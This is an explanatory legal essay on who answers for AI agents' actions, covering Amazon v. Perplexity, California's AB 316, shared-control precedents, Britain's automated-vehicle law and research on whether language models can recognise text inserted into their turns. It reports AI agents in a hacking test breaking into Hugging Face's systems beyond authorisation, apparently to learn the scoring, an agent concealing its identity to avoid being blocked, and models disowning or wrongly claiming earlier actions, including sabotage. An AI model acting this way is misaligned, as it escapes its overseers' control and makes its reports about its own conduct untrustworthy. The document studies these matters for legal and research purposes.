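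Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not allow such products into its store. Perplexity chose not to have the assistant identify itself, which would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued that the assistant's autonomous actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed them. Perplexity argued that the software had no intent apart from what the user told it to do, so any intent was the user's. The trial court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the store while the case continued.

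The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person, and that the assistant is only a tool. The court therefore had to decide whether Perplexity had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. He concluded that, on the evidence so far, the user had entered them with the assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not alone count as entry.

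The court asked who had entered. Asking which controller chose the actions would have given a different answer, because Perplexity's servers selected the assistant's steps. If someone walks around a building while a friend gives directions over the phone, the walker is the one who enters. This comparison supports the court only partly, because the walker can refuse each instruction, whereas Perplexity's software can carry out a step before the user has considered it.

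The nearest precedent, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), also made the decision harder. There, the same court held a company liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though users had agreed to share the promotion. Judge Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had assumed, without discussion, that the company had accessed Facebook's computers.

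Two of the court's reasons are specific to criminal statutes. Courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and the hacking law is mainly criminal, although Amazon was using it in a civil case. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity break in. Neither reason would matter much if, for example, the assistant had ordered the wrong medicine and the user sued for negligence. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in such a claim. It also left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself.

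Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's advice on the ruling, concludes that the product's architecture decided the case. An agent that contacted a website's servers directly, instead of through the user's device, might produce a different result. The route of the traffic is a reasonable test of who entered a computer, but a poor general test of whose act something was. The company could change the answer by rerouting its traffic, even if the same model made the same choices for the same customer.

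The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, considers the ruling technically correct because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. A software trade association argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control and created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator answers for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On 10 September, the court refused to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

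Amazon then amended its complaint and now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In November the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim helps Amazon because employees' acts are much easier to attribute to a company than a program's acts are. The judge dismissed part of the amended suit by 1 December but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

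Companies can also design their agents so that outsiders see only the user. Meta has told users of its Muse assistant that the assistant's browsing "will appear as your activity", according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. A website's log may therefore show a customer clicking when Muse chose the click. The log is good evidence of whose account the agent used but weak evidence of who chose its actions. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026 for violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, which bind the shopper and not Meta, although Amazon's complaints were about Meta's conduct.

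### What California's statute leaves open

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI system, but it preserves any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and evidence on the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The following arguments by the delivery robot's operator show which defences the bill bars and which it allows.

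| The operator's argument | Does the statute bar it? |
|---|---|
| The safety process decided to swerve on its own, so we are not liable | Yes, if the process counts as AI |
| The supplier was at fault for designing it to swerve | No, this concerns another entity's fault |
| We could not have foreseen a swerve in that passage | No, this concerns foreseeability |
| The robot would have hit the pedestrian even without the swerve | No, this concerns causation |

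The second argument in effect blames another controller. The operator can ask a jury to assign a share of fault to the supplier but not to the safety process, since a program is presumably neither a person nor an entity. In practice, the bar stops a defendant from blaming a machine with no company behind it, or from treating the machine's independence as a defense in itself.

The statute's definition of AI may also matter, because it covers only systems that "infer from the input" how to generate their outputs. A simple backup controller that applies fixed equations arguably does not do this, so the statute might not bar a defence that blames it. The operator would still gain little, because the backup would be an ordinary machine that the operator had chosen to use.

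The preserved defences address an objection to an earlier version of the bill. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted the bill's aim but feared that courts would use it to exclude any evidence about an AI system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case, and that defendants could still present evidence in rebuttal. The final text makes this explicit. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from one of the bill's sponsors, reports that Senate amendments removed the opposition.

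The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument the statute bars, so the statute may change few results. The Children's Advocacy Institute defended it mainly as a precaution. If companies could blame AI, injured people would have no recourse, because AI has no insurance or bank account. Even an argument that eventually fails can delay a settlement for years. The letter compares an AI company to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog. Under California's statute, the company could still try to show that someone else was at fault, just as the dog's owner could try to show that a neighbour had left the gate open.

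Foreseeability may be the hardest part to apply. An engineer might testify that a learned system did something nobody had programmed or predicted. The defendant can use this testimony to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but not that the system acted autonomously and is therefore to blame. A jury may not see much difference between the two arguments. A plaintiff's best reply is probably to describe the danger more generally. The operator may not have foreseen a particular swerve, but it could have foreseen that a robot travelling above the speed limit might hurt someone.

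### An intrusion that nobody authorised

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had not authorised the intrusion, so the incident is a useful case for examining how far an unauthorised act can still count as the principal's.

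The rules on authority do not help Hugging Face. The agents had no actual authority to break in, and apparent authority is irrelevant because nothing OpenAI had said led Hugging Face to let them in. OpenAI could ratify the intrusion only by knowingly adopting it.

If the rule on employers applied to programs, it would be more promising. The Morrisons auditor was trying to hurt his employer. If METR was right about the agents, they were closer to the bus driver, who used forbidden means in the course of a job his employer had given him. This comparison is the strongest argument from the employment cases for attributing the break-in to OpenAI. But courts assume an employee has purposes of his own when they work out what his purpose was, and it is unclear what would count as a personal vendetta for an AI agent.

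If the agents were instruments, as the Restatement holds, OpenAI cannot say that somebody else broke in. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Comet also helps OpenAI less than it helped Perplexity, because the court could attribute Comet's access to a customer, whereas OpenAI was running the test itself. But the hacking law also requires intentional access, and if nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, it is hard to see where the intention would come from. Innocent agency would fail for the same reason, because it relies on someone like the mother in *R v Michael*, who had the intention that the boy lacked.

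A negligence claim would avoid this difficulty. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care in isolating or supervising the agents, and that this failure caused the loss. OpenAI could therefore owe compensation without having committed a crime. Its lack of authorisation for the intrusion would be a partial defence at best, since the complaint would be that OpenAI failed to prevent it.

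The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, have proposed a way to fill the gap in intention. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, they separate an AI system's status as a legal person from the attribution of its conduct and from governance, which includes liability rules and insurance. They would reserve legal personhood for humans and the entities the law already recognises. But they argue that the law could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and attribute it to a developer, deployer, integrator or user.

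They suggest five considerations for deciding when to do this:

- how far the system went beyond what a human had directed
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain or reconstruct
- where it was operating, including whether the setting was high-risk

The Hugging Face intrusion would probably score highly on the first two, which makes the proposal attractive to a victim. But as an agent departs further from its instructions, its conduct looks more intentional and less like anything that a person at the company intended. Gervais and Nay can answer that the law already attributes intentions to corporations, which have no minds. The comparison is imperfect, because a corporation's intention usually comes from employees who had it. If no employee had it, calling the company's conduct intentional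 would be close to strict liability, which legislators could adopt openly.

Some claims do not depend on the proposal. Mondaq's summary cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot. The court allowed several claims to proceed on allegations about the product's design and the foreseeability of harm, without first deciding whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person.

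The considerations also deal mainly with whether to treat conduct as intentional, and much less with which company should answer for it, which is the harder question when several controllers were involved. A paper by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority discusses how private law should distribute responsibility among developers, tool and platform providers, deployers and users. According to Mondaq, the paper does not prescribe a single answer. In the robot's case, the parties that could be held responsible would include the planner's developer, the supplier of the safety process, and the operator that ran both in one machine.

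## Two controllers at once: how courts and statutes have chosen between them

Long before anyone built a delivery robot, courts decided cases about overlapping control, involving workers lent to another employer, two people at one steering wheel, ships under local pilots and soldiers under two commands. Some of these rulings hold one controller responsible, and others allow both to be held responsible. For some activities, a statute or a settled rule decides in advance who is responsible. The robot's operator and its supplier could both draw arguments from these rules, although nobody wrote them for programs.

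### A crane driver on loan

The Mersey Docks and Harbour Board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores loading a ship in Liverpool. The driver worked the crane carelessly and injured a man checking the cargo. The hire contract made the driver the stevedores' employee for the job, and they told him what to lift but not how to work the crane. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* (1946), the House of Lords held that the Board was still liable for his negligence.

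The main question was who had the right to direct how the driver did his work. The driver testified, "I take no orders from anybody", which did not help the Board. As his usual employer, the Board had to prove that responsibility for him had passed to the stevedores, and it could not.

Liability depends on which instruction went wrong. According to Brightmine's *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board Ltd v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd*, a summary for employers, the stevedores would have been liable if the fault had lain in the way they used the crane. An order to lift a load over somebody's head would presumably have been their fault, while swinging the load carelessly was the Board's. Two firms can agree which of them will bear the cost, but Brightmine adds that the terms of a hire contract cannot affect liability to the injured person.

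Responsibility does sometimes pass to the borrower. Law Gazette's *Bounced into liability* describes Hawley v Luminar Leisure (2006), in which a security company supplied a nightclub with a bouncer who badly injured someone outside it. The Court of Appeal held the club's owner, not the security company, liable as his temporary employer because the club's managers controlled how he did his job. The stevedores lacked the crane driver's skill, but a nightclub manager can easily tell a bouncer how to treat customers. The test therefore tends to favour a party that borrows an expert, even if that party chose the task and set the pace.

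### Defendants with more than one personality

Criminal courts have faced a version of this problem in which both controllers share a body. In dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, two or more personalities take turns controlling a person's actions, and one may not remember what another did.

An Ohio judge convicted Grimsley of drunk driving after a test found 0.21% alcohol in her blood, and the law presumed impairment at 0.10%. She argued that she was not responsible because Robin, her primary personality, had not been driving. News of a lump in her breast had made her switch to Jennifer, a personality with a drinking problem. Robin did not know what Jennifer was doing, could not control her, and remembered very little of it. Her defense combined the selection, prevention and knowledge claims, and the prosecution appears to have accepted the psychiatric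 evidence behind them.

In *State v. Grimsley* (1982), the Ohio Court of Appeals rejected Robin Grimsley's argument that she was not responsible for driving drunk because another personality was in control. The court held that there was "only one person driving the car", and that it did not matter which personality was in control if that personality was conscious and acting voluntarily. The judges also thought that excusing Grimsley because she remembered so little would excuse every defendant with a blocked memory. They reversed the conviction, but only because the trial court had wrongly denied her a jury. Drunk driving in Ohio required no guilty state of mind, so the case is a limited guide to more serious crimes, although the court also rejected her insanity defence.

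Eleven years later, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit took a different approach in *United States of America v. Bridget M. Denny-Shaffer* (1993). Denny-Shaffer, a nurse, posed as a medical student, took a baby from a hospital in New Mexico and drove to Texas, where she told a former boyfriend that the child was his. Experts for both sides diagnosed her with multiple personality disorder. They agreed that her host personality, Gidget, had not consciously taken part in the abduction, and that a personality called Rina had, perhaps with another called Bridget.

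The trial judge considered only the personalities in control at the time. Nobody could show that those personalities had failed to understand what they were doing, so he refused to consider an insanity defence, found Denny-Shaffer guilty and sentenced her to 63 months in prison. The appeals court ordered a new trial. It held that a jury could find her insane if she proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that her disorder had left the host personality unable to appreciate what was happening or that it was wrong.

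Under the ruling, the host could still be guilty of kidnapping after the baby was taken, because the crime continues for as long as the kidnapper holds the victim, and Denny-Shaffer had the baby for nearly two weeks. If Gidget discovered that the child was stolen and kept him, a jury could convict her, although the defence could reply that concealing what other personalities have done is part of the disorder. Judge Logan, who agreed with the result, noted that the host might also have helped to plan the crime. Somebody had spent months faking a pregnancy, collected baby clothes and checked the former boyfriend's blood type.

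In *Assessing the Criminal Responsibility of Individuals with Multiple Personality Disorder* (1997), the lawyer and psychologist Stephen Behnke identifies three rival tests in the case law and contrasts them with his own position and that of the legal scholar Elyn Saks. The table shows how each would apply to the abduction.

| Test | Whose state of mind matters | Result for Denny-Shaffer |
|---|---|---|
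| Personality in control (Behnke's reading of *Grimsley*) | Rina's, and perhaps Bridget's | Guilty, unless they were insane |
| Each personality separately (*State v. Rodrigues*, Hawaii, 1984) | Every personality's | Unclear, because the court did not explain what one innocent personality would mean |
| Host (*Denny-Shaffer*) | Gidget's | Not guilty by reason of insanity, if Gidget could not appreciate the act |
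| Any innocent personality (Saks) | Every personality's | Excused, because some personalities took no part |
| Whole person (Behnke) | The woman's, in the state she was then in | Guilty, unless she was insane in that state |

Saks argues that personalities are enough like persons for the law to treat them as persons, and that punishing an innocent one is as bad as punishing an innocent stranger. She objects that the host has no special claim to be the defendant, since a different personality can later become the host. Behnke replies that personalities are mental states and only a person can commit a crime. His test usually gives the same verdict as the first one in the table, but he reaches it without asking which personality the court is trying.

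The Tenth Circuit's position is hard to defend against either of them. It refused to recognise personalities as separate legal persons. Because nobody can aid herself, it would not let a jury convict the host of aiding the others. Yet it allowed one personality's ignorance to excuse the whole woman. Its best argument is that the law has long declined to punish people who could not know what they were doing, and imprisoning Denny-Shaffer would mean imprisoning Gidget. The defence seldom works, according to MDedge's *Dissociative identity disorder*, a review for psychiatrists.

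The court quoted one definition of a host as the personality that controls the body for most of a given period. The robot's planner fits that definition because it does nearly all the driving. Under a host test, the robot's owner could disown the swerve and anything else the robot did in an emergency. That would be a bad rule for machines, because a manufacturer could assign every dangerous manoeuvre to a backup that seldom runs. The court's reason for its test also doesn't apply here, since making the owner pay does not punish an unaware planner. *Grimsley* is the better model because there was one robot in the passage and one owner answers for it.

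### When both controllers answer

English courts have held that two people can drive the same car at once, so a court need not always choose one controller over the other. In *Langman v Valentine* (1952), a driving instructor sat beside a learner with one hand on the steering wheel and the other on the handbrake, and the court treated both as drivers. In *Tyler v Whatmore* (1975), a passenger leaned across and steered while the man in the driver's seat worked the pedals. The court held that she was driving too, although she could not have moved the car without him.

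On this approach, the fact that one person was driving doesn't imply that the other wasn't. Both people aren't automatically guilty of whatever happens, because a charge of careless driving still requires carelessness by the person charged. The instructor in *Langman* also had his hands on the controls, whereas Fischer and Ravizza's imagined instructor never needed to touch his.

The law on employers' liability took longer to reach the same point. For almost two centuries, English lawyers assumed that only one employer at a time could be liable for a loaned worker's negligence. The Court of Appeal abandoned that assumption in *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others* (2005). Darwell, the subcontractor responsible for the ducting in a factory's new air conditioning, had hired a fitter and his mate from another firm, CAT. The mate crawled through a duct and damaged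 the sprinkler system, which flooded the factory (CMS Law-Now, *Recent Health and Safety cases round-up*, 2006).

Each firm said the other alone was liable. CAT employed the mate, but a fitter working for Darwell supervised the job overall. The trial judge held CAT alone liable, according to RICS's *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others* (2005). The Court of Appeal held both firms liable, and each had to pay half, as Mondaq's *Vicarious liability* reports.

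The two appeal judges reached this result for different reasons. Lord Justice May asked whose responsibility it was to prevent the careless act. XpertHR's *Employer's liability* notes that the sensible answer will sometimes be both employers. In this case, a supervisor from either firm could have told the mate to keep out of the duct. Lord Justice Rix gave more weight to integration, meaning whether the worker was so much a part of both businesses that both should answer for him. The two approaches can give different answers. For example, a specialist who comes in for one afternoon may take orders from a firm without being part of its business, and a surgeon may be central to a hospital that cannot tell her how to operate.

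*Mersey Docks* still applies after *Viasystems* where only one employer has any real control. According to Building Law Monthly's *Dual vicarious liability is legally possible*, two employers are most likely to both be liable where one hires out labour to the other and both keep control over what the worker does. *Viasystems* also gives each employer less reason to blame the other, since the claimant no longer loses by suing the wrong one.

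### Soldiers under two commands

States that lend soldiers to the United Nations usually keep the power to discipline and withdraw them, while a UN commander directs operations. When the soldiers do wrong, the state can therefore say that the UN was in charge. The Dutch Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights have treated this disclaimer very differently.

Hasan Nuhanović was an interpreter at a Dutch battalion's base near Srebrenica, Bosnia. After Bosnian Serb forces captured the town in July 1995, the battalion let him stay but made his father and brother leave, and the Serb forces killed them. The Dutch state argued that the battalion had been under UN command. In 2013, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that responsibility depended on who had effective control over the particular conduct. It held that the same conduct could be attributed to both the state and the UN, and that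 the state could have effective control without countermanding a UN order. The Dutch government had been closely involved in decisions about the evacuation after the town fell, and it could have prevented the two men's removal. This made the Netherlands responsible, so the court did not have to decide whether the UN was too.

The European Court had looked further up the chain of command in *Behrami and Saramati* (2007). In Kosovo, boys found an unexploded cluster bomblet in an area where French troops were operating. It killed one and badly injured his brother. Another man complained that troops in the NATO-led force had detained him unlawfully. The court found that a UN mission was responsible for clearing the bombs, so it attributed the failure to clear them to the UN. It attributed the detention to the UN too, because it found that the UN Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and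 control" while delegating operational command. The UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so neither case could proceed.

The Dutch court's approach is better suited than the ultimate-authority test to finding out who could have changed what happened, although it requires much more evidence about who was talking to whom. The Security Council sits in New York and could hardly have supervised an individual detention. The ultimate-authority test does have some merit. The European Court worried that reviewing what states do on UN missions would interfere with those missions, and governments might lend fewer soldiers if they had to answer for each operation. The Dutch court rejected a similar plea for judicial restraint, partly because attributing everything to a distant body with immunity from suit leaves most victims with nobody to sue.

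Even a finding of control does not settle how much a party must pay. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court considered about 350 other men whom the battalion had not allowed to stay in the base. It held the state liable for 10% of their relatives' losses because it estimated that the men would have had a 10% chance of escaping the Serb forces if they had been able to stay.

### Ships under compulsory pilots

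Many ports require large ships to take on a local pilot, who knows the channel and directs the navigation while the master remains in command. In the nineteenth century, an English shipowner could escape liability for a collision by showing that the pilot alone was at fault and that the law had required the ship to take one. The defence rested on the reasonable idea that employers are liable for their workers partly because they choose them, and the owner had not chosen the pilot.

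The defence failed if the crew had contributed to the collision, so both sides had reason to argue about every order and every lookout. When it succeeded, it could leave the victim with a claim against a pilot who could not pay for a ship. Parliament abolished the defence in the Pilotage Act 1913. Under the Pilotage Act 1987, the fact that pilotage is compulsory does not affect the liability of the owner or master. Parliament had changed its view of who should bear the loss, although pilots and crews still divided control of the ship as before.

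American law reached a compromise. In *The China* (1868), a steamship leaving New York under a compulsory pilot sank another vessel through the pilot's fault. The US Supreme Court held the ship itself liable, so the victims could have it seized and sold. The court noted that a claim against the pilot alone would often be worthless. But in 1901 it decided that a shipowner was not personally liable for a compulsory pilot's negligence. If a ship worth $2 million causes $5 million of damage in this way, the victims can recover $2 million from the ship, but the pilot's negligence alone does not make the owner liable for the rest.

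One argument for making the ship or its owner pay is that they benefit from the pilot's work, since he is there to bring that ship and its cargo safely into port. The argument does not depend on who chose the pilot or who could have corrected him. Its weakness is that other ships in the channel also benefit from having a competent pilot nearby, and nobody proposes making them pay too.

### Britain's rule for automated cars

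Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also decides in advance who is responsible, but it protects the human instead of removing a defence. It creates the role of "user-in-charge" for someone in an authorised automated vehicle who could take control but is not doing so while the system drives. Under the Act's second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), this person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that a company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

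The user remains the driver for other legal purposes. The immunity does not cover offences that depend on the driver's own condition, such as drunk driving, and it does not cover unpaid tolls or leaving the car parked illegally. A user also loses the immunity by tampering with the car so that the system operates where it is not authorised to, or by knowingly letting someone else tamper with it in this way.

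The immunity can also end when the vehicle issues a transition demand (a warning to take over) and the response time allowed by its authorisation, say ten seconds, runs out.

| What happens after the demand | Who is steering at the crash | Is the user immune? |
|---|---|---|
| The user does nothing and the car crashes at 8 seconds | The system | Yes |
| The user takes over at 6 seconds and crashes at 8, because of something the system did earlier | The user | Yes, unless careless driving after taking over also contributed |
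| The user does nothing and the car crashes at 12 seconds | The system | No, unless the crash resulted from the vehicle's breach of a particular kind of authorisation requirement |

The rule in the second row is sensible for a user who takes over when the situation is already dangerous. She is the acting controller at impact, but the Act requires of her only what a careful and competent driver could have done from that position.

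In the third row, the user may lose her protection while the system is still steering. She can then no longer end the case by showing that the system was driving, but a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence, for example by showing that it was careless to ignore the warning. The Act expressly avoids treating her as having caused vehicle behaviour that she did not cause.

A user who claims the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and, generally, that the transition period had not ended. *Mersey Docks* and *Denny-Shaffer* also put the burden on the party making the disclaimer. This is fair if that party can get the evidence, but much less fair to a driver when the car's manufacturer holds the logs. For the exception in the third row, the Act requires the user only to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond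 reasonable doubt. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) expects data on whether the human or the system had control to be fundamental to insurance claims as well.

None of this protects anyone yet, because the government has not finished the system for authorising vehicles. Only the Act's general provisions took effect when it passed in 2024, and ministers have been bringing in the rest piecemeal. The extended offence of tampering with a vehicle began on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, and most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services followed in May.

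On 17 June 2026 the roads minister, Simon Lightwood, opened a consultation on the safety principles for authorising vehicles. He said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final version would go to Parliament in 2027. Both Houses must approve it. The draft does not cover the handover back to the user. The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), leaves that to the wider regulations, and until the details are settled, nobody can say how long a British driver will have to respond. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the trade body techUK expects the remaining consultation on those regulations around the turn of the year. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), which summarises a letter to a parliamentary committee, gives late 2027 as the expected date for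 the full framework.

### If the robot's safety process is on lease

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot leases the safety process from another firm. The supplier's engineers monitor and update the process remotely, and under the lease only the supplier may decide how it reacts to danger. The operator decides where the robot goes. It also has a maintenance password that would let it disable swerving, although the lease forbids this. If we treat the process as a worker on loan, who is answerable for the swerve depends on which test we apply.

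| Test | Where it comes from | Who answers for the swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Right to direct how the work is done | *Mersey Docks* | The supplier |
| Actual power to prevent the act | *Nuhanović* | Both |
| Ultimate authority | *Behrami and Saramati* | The operator, which put the process in the robot and can remove it |
| Integration into the business | Rix in *Viasystems* | The operator, and probably the supplier, because its engineers run the process day to day |
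| Benefit | An argument for shipowners' liability | Both, since one earns delivery fees and the other earns rent |
| Rule fixed in advance | Pilotage Act 1987 | The operator |

The operator would argue for the right to direct as the test. It could compare itself to the stevedores, who chose the crane's task but did not control how the driver moved the levers. The supplier would reply that the operator brought the robot into the passage at 1.5 times the speed limit, which looks more like a fault in how the hirer used the crane. Both arguments are sound because they concern different commands. Under this test, the supplier could therefore be responsible for the swerve and the operator for the speed.

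The tests also create different incentives before an accident. If liability follows actual power to prevent harm, the operator has a reason to throw away the password, even though it might need it to stop a dangerous robot. If liability follows the right to direct, the supplier has a reason to fill the lease with clauses that give the operator rights it will never use. *Mersey Docks* offers some protection against this, because the court looked past the contract to what happened on the dock. The integration test is harder to manipulate, since the operator cannot run its delivery business without a safety process, but it is also vaguer. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether a supplier that sends an update once a year is part of that business.

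A rule like *Viasystems* would be the most useful for the pedestrian, because it would allow a claim against both firms and leave them to divide the cost. But a supplier with little influence over the accident may have to pay the whole sum if the operator is insolvent. Always holding the operator liable would be simpler still, and the operator could insure against that liability and negotiate a lower rent in return.

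The employment tests concern people, and the law generally treats a program as an instrument, so a court would have to extend the law to apply the tests to the process itself. It could apply them as they stand if one of the supplier's engineers had been watching a camera feed and had triggered the swerve by hand. She would be a skilled worker on loan, and the supplier would start with the burden of proving that responsibility for her had passed to the operator.

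## Checking a machine's own statement that it did not act

A party that denies an act often has to prove the denial, and a language model can produce what looks like testimony. Suppose the delivery robot's operator uses a language model to answer messages from the public, and a transcript shows the model promising the injured pedestrian £5,000. When the operator's lawyer asks about the promise, the model replies, "That was not me." The reply is true if someone else wrote the promise into the model's turn as a prefill. The lawyer needs to know how often such replies are true.

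### What the model has to go on

A language model keeps no separate memory of having written its earlier turns. Each time it replies, the software gives it the whole conversation as text, with markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. These markers don't show who wrote the text in a turn, so the model can't use them to detect a prefill, which is text that someone else put in the model's turn.

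The model can still compare the sentence with what it would probably have written, because at every point in a text it calculates how likely each possible next word is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes two ways to make this comparison. The model could work out afresh what it would have said, or it could refer back to its prior "intentions", Lindsey's term for the predictions it computed just before the sentence began.

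Both methods test whether the model was likely to write the sentence, not whether it did. Suppose a model asked to choose a drink answers "tea" 95% of the time and "coffee" 5% of the time. If it answers "coffee", that answer will later look inserted, while a "tea" that somebody inserted will look like the model's own. Asking a more careful question cannot fix this unless the insertion left some other trace in the text.

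### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested nine of the company's Claude models. Lindsey gave each model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own answer. The next message asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

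Lindsey then added a pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To find the pattern, Lindsey recorded the activity when a user asked about bread and subtracted the average activity for 100 other words. The pattern was added while the model was processing the original sentence, before it reached the inserted word. This made Claude Opus 4.1 less likely to disown the word. In some replies it made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind.

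The test covered 50 pairs of sentences and words. To check whether any interference would make the model more accepting, Lindsey also tried adding the pattern for an unrelated word and compared the effects. In a second check, Lindsey added the right pattern only after the inserted word, while the model was processing the follow-up question, and this did not have a similar effect.

The visible text was the same with and without the added pattern, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal activity. The 2025 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that part of the network compares each output with the predictions that came before it. A model's denial is therefore better evidence that it did not act than it would be if the model were only reacting to odd wording. But the experiment shows that someone who can alter the model's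 internal activity can make it claim words it did not generate as its own.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the test. In a separate experiment, Lindsey told the models that a pattern might be added to their internal activity and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the pattern about 20% of the time. The publicly released versions of Claude raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an added pattern. These figures measure how well a model notices such interference, not how well it disowns inserted words.

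Lindsey warns that such abilities are highly unreliable and usually fail. The experiments used only a few wordings, the added patterns may have carried meanings besides the intended one, and models don't encounter such interference in ordinary use. Lindsey also draws no conclusion about whether the models are conscious, so the results would not satisfy someone who applied Locke's test of ownership.

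An unrelated word is also an easy case, because "bread" fits a randomly chosen sentence much less well than a promise of £5,000 fits a conversation with an injured pedestrian.

### Whole answers that the model did not write

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used more natural insertions. They wrote about 1,500 questions about everyday preferences, such as whether the model would choose a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text that favoured the other option and asked the model whether it had written all the earlier text attributed to it.

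Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "not me" in 34% of cases when the insertion was in its reasoning, 35% when it was at the start of its answer, and 9% when it was a complete earlier reply. It never disowned unaltered text.

The 9% is the most relevant figure for the £5,000 promise, because the promise also appears as a complete earlier reply. In another 28% of those cases, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference but still answered "me". In one conversation, the researchers inserted a reply that chose the manicured lawn. Opus 4.5 switched to the wildflower garden and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued." A person who said this would seem to be admitting to the earlier statement, but somebody else had written Opus 4.5's first answer.

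At these rates, a model's claim that it wrote a reply is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody inserted the earlier reply. If Opus 4.5 answers "me", that chance falls only to 9.2%, because the model also answers "me" for 91% of inserted replies.

The test produced no false denials, but no finite test can show that the true rate is exactly zero, and even a low rate would make a denial much weaker evidence. If Opus 4.5 disowned 1% of its own replies, false denials would be as common as true ones at these odds, and a reply it disowned would have only a 50% chance of having been inserted.

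Style seems to strongly influence whether a model flags inserted text. When the researchers rewrote the insertions in pirate dialect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 99.7% of them and Opus 4.5 flagged 93.2%, but DeepSeek V3 flagged none. A model that answers "not me" may therefore be detecting only that the text doesn't sound like its usual output. That mismatch is some evidence about authorship, but an operator could also cause it by telling the model to write in an unfamiliar style.

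The models also rarely mentioned tampering unless asked. Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's turns in ordinary conversations and told 14 models simply to continue. Every model mentioned possible tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. Some of the same models did much better when asked to rate how suspicious a turn was. Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The lawyer can therefore infer almost nothing if the operator's model never objected to the £5,000 promise during the conversation.

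### Disowning failures and claiming successes

People who want to avoid blame have a motive to deny their part in what went wrong and take credit for what went right. Language models' answers can follow the same pattern, whether or not the models have anything like a motive.

Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. Each transcript presented the wrongdoing as the tested model's own earlier actions. After the model continued the transcript, the researchers asked whether it had produced the previous messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

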